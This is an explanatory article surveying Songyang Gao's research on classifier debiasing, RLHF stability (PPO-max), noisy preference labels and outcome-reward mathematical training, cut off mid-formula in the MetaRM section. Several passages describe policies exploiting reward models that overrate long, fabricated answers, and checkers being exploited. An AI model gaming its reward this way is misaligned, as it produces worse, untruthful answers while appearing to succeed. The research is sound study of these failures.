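# Songyang Gao's research on stabilizing RLHF and aligning language models without training

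## Songyang Gao's early work on dataset bias, and how RLHF works

Songyang Gao is a language-model researcher who worked in the natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai and later at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Gao's best-known papers are about alignment, which means making a language model's answers follow what people want. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) is about keeping that training stable, Part II (2024) is about noisy preference data, and *Linear Alignment* (2024) steers a model toward a stated preference without training it. Gao's earlier papers, from 2022 and 2023, are about text classifiers that get the right answer for the wrong reason.

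Nearly everything in the public record is joint work, so author order matters. In November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 19 conference papers and 33 preprints under the name Songyang Gao, with considerable overlap between the two. Gao is first author on four of the 19: *Kernel-Whitening* (2022), *DSRM* and a paper on detecting adversarial inputs (both 2023), and *Linear Alignment*. On Part I of *Secrets of RLHF*, Gao is third of 27 authors and one of three equal first authors. On Part II, Gao is eleventh of 27, so there is little basis for crediting any particular idea in it to Gao. Three papers on how models use external tools list Junjie Ye first and Gao third or fifth, and the 2025 report on the Intern-S1 model includes Gao in a long alphabetical list. Two dblp entries, on speech recognition and on vision-language training data, share no co-author with the rest and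 may be by someone else with the same name.

By December 2025, Gao's work had moved toward mathematics. That month's *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which lists the same Shanghai laboratory affiliation as *Linear Alignment*, describes a system that works on a problem in rounds. After each round, one component compresses the reasoning into lemmas and another checks them. The next round starts from the lemmas that passed, which gets around the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. The system scored 26 of 35 points on the five non-geometry problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It officially entered the 2025 Chinese Mathematics Olympiad and scored 102 of 126, above the 78 required for gold. Gao is the first of the paper's five equal contributors. *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large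 Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from the 2026 ICLR conference, describes a language-model agent for geometry. Gao is fourth of that paper's ten authors.

### Dataset bias

A classifier suffers from dataset bias when it learns a cue that happens to correlate with the label in its training data and then fails on data where the cue is missing or misleading. The usual example is natural language inference, where a classifier must decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, pairs that share many words tend to be labeled "entailment", so a classifier can get many of them right just by counting shared words.

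*CausalAPM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the trick with two sentences, "The doctor paid the actor" and "The doctor was paid by the actor". They use almost the same words but reverse who paid whom. BERT, a 2018 language model commonly fine-tuned into classifiers, wrongly labels the pair "entailment".

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built HANS, a test set in which word overlap doesn't help predict the label. Fine-tuned BERT correctly classifies 84.3% of MNLI's own test pairs (the in-distribution score) but only 61.1% of the pairs in HANS (the out-of-distribution score), where guessing would give 50%. The effect is starker in paraphrase detection. After training on question pairs from the website Quora, BERT labels nearly every pair that reuses the same words a duplicate. On PAWS, a test set full of scrambled sentences, it correctly classifies 96.9% of the true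 paraphrases but only 9.8% of the non-paraphrases.

The common remedy at the time was to find the training examples that fit the shortcut and give them less weight. This often meant first training a small, weak model to spot them, which added a second training stage. It also lost whatever the classifier could have learned about meaning from those examples. Gao and Shihan Dou, a Fudan colleague, worked instead on changing the features the classifier reads, leaving the examples alone.

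### Kernel-Whitening

BERT turns a sentence pair into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and a final layer predicts the label from it. In *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) divide the information in the embedding into features the task needs and features it does not, such as word overlap. In a biased dataset the two kinds are correlated, so the unneeded features raise the classifier's confidence in particular labels. They argue that removing this correlation would make the classifier draw a decision boundary that ignores the unneeded features.

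Whitening is a standard way to remove correlation from data. It subtracts the mean, rotates the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The data then have variance one in every direction.

Take two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Let x₁ measure how far the meaning supports entailment and x₂ measure word overlap. Their sum has variance 3.6, their difference has variance 0.4, and the sum and the difference do not correlate with each other. So the whitened features are

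u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√3.6 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√0.4.

Whitening moves a typical pair, high on both features, from (1, 1) to about (1.05, 0). It moves a pair like the doctor and the actor, with high overlap and no entailment, from (−1, 1) to about (0, −3.16). Both points were 1.41 from the centre before whitening, but afterwards the misleading pair is three times as far out as the typical one and has a much greater effect on training.

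The example also shows a weakness in the argument. One can solve for x₁ and x₂ from u₁ and u₂, so the cue is still in the embedding, and a linear classifier can draw the same boundaries after whitening as before. Any gain must come from which boundary training finds, or from information lost when the method keeps fewer dimensions.

Gao and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that correlation only measures straight-line dependence. Suppose x₁ is spread evenly around zero and x₂ equals x₁². Their correlation is zero, so whitening leaves the relation untouched, even though x₁ completely determines x₂. The kernel method maps the data into a space with many more coordinates. If x₁² is one of those coordinates, the curved relation becomes a straight one, and a linear step can remove it.

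A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two mapped points without computing the mapping. *Kernel-Whitening* uses the radial basis function kernel, which is close to 1 for similar embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. But whitening needs actual coordinates, and getting them exactly would mean decomposing a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, of which there can be hundreds of thousands. The Nyström approximation replaces the full set with a small sample S:

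φ(x) = G(x,S) · G(S,S)^(−1/2)

G(x,S) lists the similarity of x to each member of the sample, and G(S,S) contains the similarities between members of the sample. The method describes a sentence pair by how much it resembles a few reference pairs, and corrects for how much those pairs resemble each other.

BERT trains on batches of 32 pairs, which are too small to be good samples. The method therefore keeps a running average of features from earlier batches and adds it to each new batch. Finally, it chooses a weight for each training example to minimize the remaining covariance between features, and the classifier trains on the new features with those weights. Like the older remedies, the method reweights examples, but it derives the weights from correlations among features, so nobody has to specify the bias in advance or train a second model to find it.

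With 384 dimensions, Kernel-Whitening raised HANS accuracy from 61.1 to 70.9, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.3 to 83.9. Little of the HANS gain came from the kernel, since plain linear whitening at the same size reached 70.4. The kernel helped more on one fact-checking test, where it raised the score from 68.3 to 70.3, but on another the 64-dimension version did slightly worse than linear whitening. On PAWS, the share of non-paraphrases recognized rose from 9.8% to 43.2%, but the share of true paraphrases recognized fell from 96.9% to 72.7%. Gao and colleagues report the best result on seven of eight benchmarks, but that count combines both versions of the method. The 64-dimension version does better on the in-distribution tests for MNLI and Quora, and the 384-dimension version does better on HANS.

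An epoch of training with this method took 34 to 38% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, while MoCaD, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, took 127 to 164% longer.

### Two related methods, and a third on robustness

Some months earlier, Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022), with Gao fourth of eight authors, had tried a similar idea in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*. Their method, DePro, approximates the kernel with random cosine functions of each feature and learns example weights that remove the remaining correlation. It then adds a purification step, which ties the sentence embedding to the words that most affect the loss. The HANS score rose to 70.3, while the MNLI score fell to 83.2. HANS still reached 68.7 without purification but only 63.2 without decorrelation, so decorrelation accounted for most of the improvement.

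CausalAPM, on which Gao and Dou are equal first authors, separates the word-overlap cue from the other information in the embedding. It compresses the embedding to 64 numbers and trains four of them to predict what fraction of words the two sentences share. An adversarial objective pushes the other 60 to carry no information about those four. The final prediction gives the four "literal" numbers a weight of only 0.15. When Gao and colleagues set that weight to zero, in-distribution accuracy dropped markedly, which suggests that part of BERT's ordinary test score depends on the shortcut. They describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the bias, which is hard to reconcile with training it to predict word overlap.

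The table gives accuracy in percent. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and the two Symmetric sets are versions of its test set that remove the cues in a claim's wording.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.1 |
| Linear whitening, 384 dimensions | 83.7 | 70.4 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 64 dimensions | 84.4 | 70.1 | 87.4 | 65.1 | 69.8 |
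| Kernel-Whitening, 384 dimensions | 83.9 | 70.9 | 87.8 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| DePro | 83.2 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| CausalAPM | 84.2 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 71.6 |

All five debiasing methods in the table score within one point of each other on HANS. The scores are averages over four or five random seeds, with no spread given, and according to the papers, results in this area vary a lot between runs. The gain of nine or ten points over BERT looks solid, but the ranking among the methods looks unreliable.

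*DSRM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier to withstand deliberate attacks. It shifts weight among clean training examples toward a worst-case mixture, without generating any attack texts. This raises BERT's accuracy on film reviews under one word-substitution attack from 10.3% to 56.3%.

### How RLHF works

The RLHF papers, which begin in July 2023, concern models that write answers instead of picking labels. Such a model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy when viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

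RLHF usually has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a range of prompts, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token of those answers. The result is the SFT model.

Next comes the reward model. The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such comparisons a second network learns to give any answer a single score r. Its loss for one comparison is

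−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which treats σ of the score gap as the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points it falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 it rises to 2.13. Only the gap counts. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score means little on its own.

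In the third stage the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. The reward model is only an approximation, learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy that strays far from those answers can collect high scores for bad text. So the policy maximizes a reduced reward:

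r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability the policy gives that answer, and π_SFT is the probability the SFT model gives it. The deduction is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, and β sets its size. If the policy makes an answer twice as likely as the SFT model does, the deduction is 0.69β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

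Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the last two stages and trains the model directly on the preference pairs. Its loss raises the probability of the chosen answer compared with that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the SFT model.

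## Keeping PPO training stable: "Secrets of RLHF" Part I

Part I of *Secrets of RLHF*, on which Gao shares first authorship with Rui Zheng and Shihan Dou, covers the reinforcement learning stage. When it came out in July 2023, RLHF runs needed several large models at once and often failed, and there was little open code, so each group had to find workable settings by expensive trial and error. Zheng, Dou, Gao and their co-authors tested the known adjustments to PPO and released their code and reward models so that others could skip some of that search. They also presented the work as *Delve into PPO* at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, with Gao again third among 19 authors.

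### One step of PPO

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT model for the KL penalty, and a critic, which predicts at every token how much reward the answer will receive. In Part I, all four had about 7 billion parameters.

A step starts with the policy writing answers to a batch of prompts, 128 in Part I. The reward model's score arrives only when an answer is complete, so the algorithm has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. It does this by looking at how the critic's prediction changes from one token to the next:

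δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the prediction given the text so far, rₜ is any reward or penalty at that token, and γ is a discount factor, usually at or near 1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 before a token and 0.5 after it, with no reward in between. Then δ is 0.3, because that token improved the outlook. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up this change and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

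Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The result A is the token's advantage. The setting λ determines how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate uses the critic's next prediction in place of all later rewards. At λ = 1 (with γ also 1), the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the reward the answer earned from that token on, minus V(sₜ). Part I used λ = 0.9.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximizes

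min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A).

With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, raising the probability increases the objective until ρ reaches 1.2, and beyond that the objective is flat. With A = −1, the objective is flat once ρ has fallen to 0.8. Meanwhile, the critic trains to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Then the policy generates new answers and the cycle repeats.

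Clipping compares the policy only with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still move it far from the SFT model. The KL penalty limits the total distance.

### Pattern collapse

In a plain implementation of PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged, which are normally signs that training has worked. But neither human raters nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The policy had settled into patterns that the reward model overrated, which Part I calls pattern collapse.

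The reward model had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. The team looked at the test pairs on which it disagreed most with human raters. In the Chinese pairs, it gave higher scores to longer answers that made up facts. When a prompt asked who Zou Kai was, the better answer correctly described an Olympic champion gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The other answer was longer and gave the wrong birth date and birthplace, but it scored much higher. In the English pairs, the reward model gave lower scores to answers that admitted to lacking information. These were the worst cases, so they don't show how common such mistakes were.

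The reward model's accuracy was also a poor predictor of problems with PPO. It came close to its final level after 200 of 1,000 training steps, yet PPO worked poorly when the team started it from the 200-step version.

The team compared good runs with bad ones and found three more useful signals. When a policy collapsed, its KL divergence from the SFT model grew, its answers became uniformly longer, and its perplexity fell. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's next-token predictions. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a very low value suggests the policy is repeating a formula.

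None of the three signals measures quality. Even the stable runs showed the same early changes in length and perplexity, which the team thought might come from a bias in the reward model. The signals can show when a run is going badly wrong, but the team found it hard to tell two similar models apart without human or GPT-4 judgments.

### What the team changed

The team ran these experiments on part of its training data and stopped each one after getting enough results. The evidence is therefore mostly training curves from one 7B Chinese model.

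**Reward scaling** divides each reward by a running standard deviation. It made no real difference.

**Reward normalization and clipping** also subtracts the running mean, then cuts off anything beyond a limit. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a reward of 3 becomes 1, which a limit of 0.3 cuts to 0.3. An outlier of 30 would also become 0.3, but so would a reward of 1.6, so a tight limit hides the difference between a decent answer and an excellent one. The 0.3 limit kept training stable for a while, but the warning signals kept rising, and the team expected a longer run to collapse too. Looser limits led to higher rewards without better human ratings. The team recommended a loose limit with another constraint.

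**Advantage normalization and clipping** does the same to the advantages. Clipping them strictly had a similar effect to clipping the rewards but was harder to tune, so the team preferred to work on the rewards.

**The token-level KL penalty** made the biggest difference. It deducts a KL term at every token, with β set to 0.05. If the policy doubles a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the deduction is 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035, so nine such tokens would cancel a reward clipped at 0.3. The AI company Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 in 2022 and seen little effect. At that weight, the deduction for nine such tokens would total only 0.006. This may explain much of the disagreement, though the two teams' rewards may not have been on the same scale. With the larger penalty, answers improved significantly while the KL divergence stayed almost at zero.

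Changing the threshold of PPO's own clip had little effect and did not give the same stability. The team also tried measuring ρ against the SFT model instead of the recent policy. Combined with the KL penalty, this made training even more stable, but the final policy was worse.

**An entropy bonus** rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. It could stabilize training, but changing its clipping threshold by 10% was enough to make a run fail, and it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty.

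**Critic pre-training** trains the critic until its predictions are accurate, before the policy starts to change. This made early training steadier. Whether the critic started as a copy of the reward model or the SFT model made little difference.

**Starting without SFT** failed. The policy lost much of its language ability, and the team concluded that supervised fine-tuning was indispensable.

### PPO-max and its evaluation

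The recommended settings, PPO-max, are:

- normalize rewards using their past mean and variance, and clip them;
- subtract the token-level KL penalty;
- start the critic from the reward model and pre-train it;
- clip the critic's loss;
- clip the overall gradient, which limits the size of each update;
- keep only a small store of past answers to train on;
- mix in ordinary pretraining text, to preserve what the model already knows.

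Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps with this recipe, but the evidence for its individual parts is uneven, and strongest for the KL penalty. Gradient clipping made no visible difference in the team's tests. In an appendix, the team advises against mixing several kinds of clipping and names two combinations that converge. The recipe uses a different one, pairing normalized rewards with a clipped critic loss.

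The team trained one English and one Chinese 7B model with PPO-max and compared each with its SFT model on new prompts. Human raters, shown one answer from each, preferred the RLHF answer on 62% of the English harmlessness prompts and the SFT answer on 5%, with the rest ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar. The SFT model had much to improve on harmlessness. In one published example, it gave a step-by-step plan when asked for a scam aimed at old people, and the RLHF model refused.

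RLHF reduced the models' share of losses to the June 2023 version of ChatGPT from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese, on harmlessness prompts judged by GPT-4. The models still trailed ChatGPT overall. All these comparisons show that RLHF improved on SFT, but the team did not directly test whether PPO-max gives better answers than a well-tuned plain PPO.

PPO training also lowered scores on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 Chinese multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Mixing in pretraining text recovered part of the loss. The C-Eval results list "PPO-max" separately from the version with pretraining text, which is confusing because the PPO-max recipe includes that text.

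The team acknowledged that it studied only one model size and prioritized stability over final performance. It also had no measure that could predict during training how good the final model would be.

### PPO against DPO

Part I did not compare PPO with DPO, which soon became popular in academic work. If DPO performed as well as PPO, there would be little reason to train a reward model and a critic. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on dialogue and programming.

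They start with an example in which DPO can go wrong. The SFT model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives answer C. The only training pair prefers A to B. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between A and B, so it reaches its minimum whenever B has probability zero. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody rated C. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, since giving C any probability would make the penalty infinite. A real language model gives every token some probability, so the penalty protects less in practice than in the example.

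In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%. The gap was much larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, where a 34B model trained with PPO solved 22.4%. The SFT model solved 15.2%, and the DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. An iterative version of DPO, trained on newly generated answers, solved 3.2%. But on APPS, another programming benchmark, the 7B PPO model scored slightly below its SFT model.

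Xu and colleagues also tested which PPO settings mattered, and their list differs from Part I's: advantage normalization, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. The table shows the results as they added these one after another. The dialogue column is the score from a separate reward model, and the APPS column is the percentage of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

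| Training | Dialogue | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 |
| Plain PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 |

Plain PPO achieved nearly all of the gain in dialogue, but it did serious damage in programming until the first change repaired it. Part I's experiments were all in dialogue, so they may well not have revealed how much these settings matter elsewhere. The moving reference model also qualifies Part I's main finding. Xu and colleagues kept the KL penalty but found that tying the policy to a fixed SFT model could limit its performance on hard tasks.

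### Training without a critic or a KL penalty

By 2025 much reinforcement learning for language models had moved to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A program marks each answer right or wrong, so training doesn't need a learned reward model. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most such systems used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also drops the critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Every token in the right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in the others gets about −0.58.

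This takes less compute, but it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same answer. The critic is supposed to do that but may not do it well. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO critics distinguish between answers but fail to track how the expected reward changes within one. That is a problem for settings like Part I's λ = 0.9. With γ = 1, a change in prediction 44 tokens later has a weight below 1%, so if the critic's predictions stay flat until the end, the final reward has almost no effect on how the early tokens of a long answer are trained. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), which used PPO on reasoning problems, found λ = 1 more stable than 0.95.

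Direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO have not shown either to be better overall. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a 3B model trained on arithmetic puzzles reached a reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a much larger study, covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic and matched those that relied on it lightly. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up. Work on tuning PPO is therefore still useful where batches are small or tasks are long.

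Later work has moved further away from the KL penalty. The best average results in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* came from training without it, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows other recent work in setting its weight to zero. This is consistent with Part I, where the penalty protected against a reward model that gave higher scores to invented facts. The penalty is less necessary when the reward comes from a program that checks a final number, because such a program is much harder to exploit.

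*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes the penalty's effect when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each right answer by e^(1/β), relative to the wrong ones. If the starting model is right 25% of the time and β is 0.5, the ideal policy is right about 71% of the time. As β shrinks toward zero, the wrong answers disappear and the right ones keep their original proportions. The penalty then serves only to preserve variety, because with no penalty at all, a policy that always gives the same right answer is just as good as a varied one.

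Checkers can be wrong too, and the penalty only partly protects against their errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. It keeps exploitation of the checker rare only if the starting model rarely exploits it and the policy stays close to that model. The same reasoning applies to Part I's reward model and its tendency to score long answers higher.

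Part I's claim that SFT is indispensable has held up less well. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, including a 7B model, the same size as Part I's. *Ring-Zero* (2026) did the same with a trillion parameters, so size alone can't explain Part I's failure without SFT. The later work had newer base models and checkable rewards, and either could account for the difference. SFT may still make answers easier to read, since a simple version of the *Ring-Zero* training produced reasoning that was hard to follow.

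### Outcome rewards in mathematics

Gao also worked on this kind of training as second author of *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (Lyu, Gao and colleagues, February 2025). Its method, OREAL, trains a model based on whether its final answer is right and does not use a critic.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, explains OREAL's training procedure. The policy writes several answers to each problem. OREAL discards problems where the answers are all right or all wrong, and picks one right and one wrong answer for each of the rest. It trains the policy to imitate the right answer while a KL constraint keeps the policy near its starting point. Lyu, Gao and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, this imitation is enough to reach the best policy under the constraint. A separate term makes the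 wrong answer less likely.

A long solution may contain thousands of tokens, most of which have little to do with whether it succeeds. OREAL therefore trains a second model alongside the policy to give each token a score w. The token's weight is max(2σ(w) − 1, 0) in a right answer and max(1 − 2σ(w), 0) in a wrong one, where σ is the sigmoid function also used in the reward model's loss. A token with w = 1 gets a weight of 0.46 in a right answer and 0 in a wrong one. With w = −1 these weights are reversed, and with w = 0 both are 0. Like a critic, this model assigns credit within an answer, but it does so without predicting future reward.

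The 7B OREAL model solved 94.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, on the first attempt, matching earlier 32B models. The 32B version solved 95.0%. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, links the 7B result to the token-level scores. Lyu, Gao and colleagues also stress the choice of starting model and training problems, so the reward method does not fully explain the results. The instructions released with the code advise evaluating the model during training and stopping early, because the best version may not be the last one.

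## Noisy preference data and reward models that generalize: "Secrets of RLHF" Part II

In Part I, policies collapsed into patterns that the reward model overrated, such as long answers with invented facts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), released six months later, is about training a reward model that makes fewer such mistakes. Four members of the group share first authorship, and Gao is listed eleventh.

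A reward model learns from people's choices, and people often disagree. The group cites agreement rates of about 63% at Anthropic and 73% at OpenAI, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random. Many of the labels in such a dataset must therefore be careless, mistaken or a matter of taste. The group wanted to identify these labels without paying people to label everything again.

### Preference strength

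The group worked with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 comparisons between chat answers. It trained ten reward models on the same pairs, in a different order each time. Each model then scored both answers in every pair, giving ten score gaps:

dᵢ = rᵢ(chosen) − rᵢ(rejected)

The mean of the ten gaps is the pair's preference strength, and their standard deviation measures how much the models differ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a strength of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer. A strength of 0 means an even chance, and a negative strength means the models on average gave a higher score to the answer the annotator rejected.

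About 25% of the pairs had a negative mean, even though training on a pair raises its gap. As a check, the group had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest means, 54.4% of those with means near zero, and 16.4% of those with the lowest.

The group also trained reward models on separate slices of the data. Training on the lowest 20% alone made a model worse at predicting the validation labels, a model trained on the next 20% learned almost nothing, and the useful information was in the remaining 60%.

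In one of the worst pairs, about studying for a test, "That's a tough one." is labeled as better than an answer with actual study advice. The pair's strength is −5.86, which implies a chance of σ(−5.86), or about 0.3%, that the label is right. This is only the models' estimate, but the label does look wrong.

### Correcting the labels

**Label flipping** swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the lowest-strength pairs. For the study pair, a model with a gap of −5.86 has a loss of about 5.86 before the swap and 0.003 after it. Training on the original label would therefore push the model strongly toward the useless answer, while training on the flipped label would barely change it. Flipping turned the lowest-strength pairs from harmful training data into useful examples.

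**Label smoothing** treats every label as slightly uncertain. With d as the score gap, the loss becomes

−(1 − α) · log σ(d) − α · log σ(−d).

If α is 0.1, the loss is smallest at a gap of 2.2, where the model assigns 90% probability to the labeled preference. Without smoothing, a larger gap always reduces the loss. Label smoothing does little about an individual bad label, since the study pair's loss only falls from 5.86 to 5.28. It is more useful against overconfidence on strong pairs, which a reward model can overfit.

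**An adaptive margin** requires a wider reward gap where the preference is stronger. The loss is −log σ(d − m), where d is the gap and m is the pair's preference strength. A pair with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 2, so the model keeps learning from it. Together, smoothing and the margin give each pair its own target gap. With α at 0.1, the loss is smallest when the gap is m + 2.2.

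The group shows the effects of these three corrections as training curves, so it is hard to say how large the effects are. Some of the same researchers, without Gao, later developed the idea further in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They use the score gap to adjust training automatically, and report more stable reward models and better final policies on several datasets. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues) takes the simpler approach of filtering the data, keeping only the pairs whose score gaps are large and consistent.

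Corrections can also hurt performance when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, on a task of designing reward functions, plain DPO beat the noise-resistant methods when no noise was added.

### Errors and disagreements

Preference strength is a circular measure, because the models used to judge the labels were trained on those same labels. The models differ only in the order of their training data. Averaging them removes errors specific to a single run, but it leaves any bias that the annotators share. If most annotators favored long answers regardless of quality, all ten models would probably learn to do the same. An annotator who chose a short, correct answer would then appear to be wrong. GPT-4's agreement is some reassurance, but GPT-4 may have the same bias.

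Minority preferences raise a similar problem. Suppose 70% of annotators like blunt answers, 30% like gentle ones, and one person labels each pair. A reward model that fits this data correctly represents the split by scoring blunt answers ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher. The pairs labeled by the minority then have a strength of −0.85. Flipping these labels makes blunt answers win every comparison, so the next reward model is trained as if everyone preferred them. A cutoff far below zero would not flip these pairs, but flipping the lowest 20% might, because only 25% of pairs have negative strength and the lowest 20% would include most of them.

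*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes the boundary between error and disagreement look even less certain. It estimates that 38.97% of HH-RLHF is noisy, well above the 25% of pairs that Part II's models voted against. It also acknowledges that preference labels rest on subjective judgment, which makes it unclear what a correct noise estimate would be.

*CleanRM* (2026) addresses the circularity by using a small set of clean labels to correct the rest. It also drops the common assumption that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. In its example, annotators who value emotional validation choose one answer, and the method counts their choice as a deviation from the "true preference" for the other. The clean labels provide information from outside the noisy dataset, but somebody has to decide whose labels are clean.

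Random errors are much less of a problem. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones reduced a reward model's average on the RewardBench test from 0.843 to 0.757. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a certain kind of loss can improve a policy even with noisy labels, because the learned reward still ranks answers correctly. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) always equals the same constant C. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss is

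(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + εC.

If ε is below one half, this is the clean loss scaled and shifted, so the best reward model is unchanged. But if most annotators make the same mistake on a certain kind of question, ε exceeds one half there and the ranking reverses.

Experiments on noise often leave out this harder case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) flips a fixed share of labels uniformly at random, which it describes as a standard protocol. Good results under that protocol are weak evidence that a method can handle a bias annotators share. Part II's method therefore looks well suited to finding obvious mistakes like the study pair, but much less safe for settling close or contested comparisons.

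### When the policy outgrows the reward model

Even with perfect labels, a reward model has to score answers unlike those in its training data. Part II tries to address this with contrastive learning and meta-learning.

Contrastive learning trains the network to tell examples apart without using labels. The network processes each example twice with small random changes, and an added loss pulls the two resulting representations together and pushes those of other examples away. The group applied this both to the answers and to the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The model still needs preference labels to learn which answer is better. A later conference paper on the same approach, *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (2024), reports better generalization and more stable reinforcement learning.

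Gao features more prominently in the meta-learning work, as fourth of 13 authors. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) begin by reporting that, when they sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model's scores for the two drew closer together as PPO went on. They took this as a sign that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish the policy's answers.

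That may be only partly right, because PPO also makes the answers themselves more alike, and similar answers should get similar scores. On harmlessness prompts, the paper's measure of similarity among answers rose from 0.07 for the SFT model to 0.47 after ordinary PPO.

Their method, MetaRM, needs no new labels. The current policy writes five answers to each prompt, and the method measures how far apart the reward model scores them:

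J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|)

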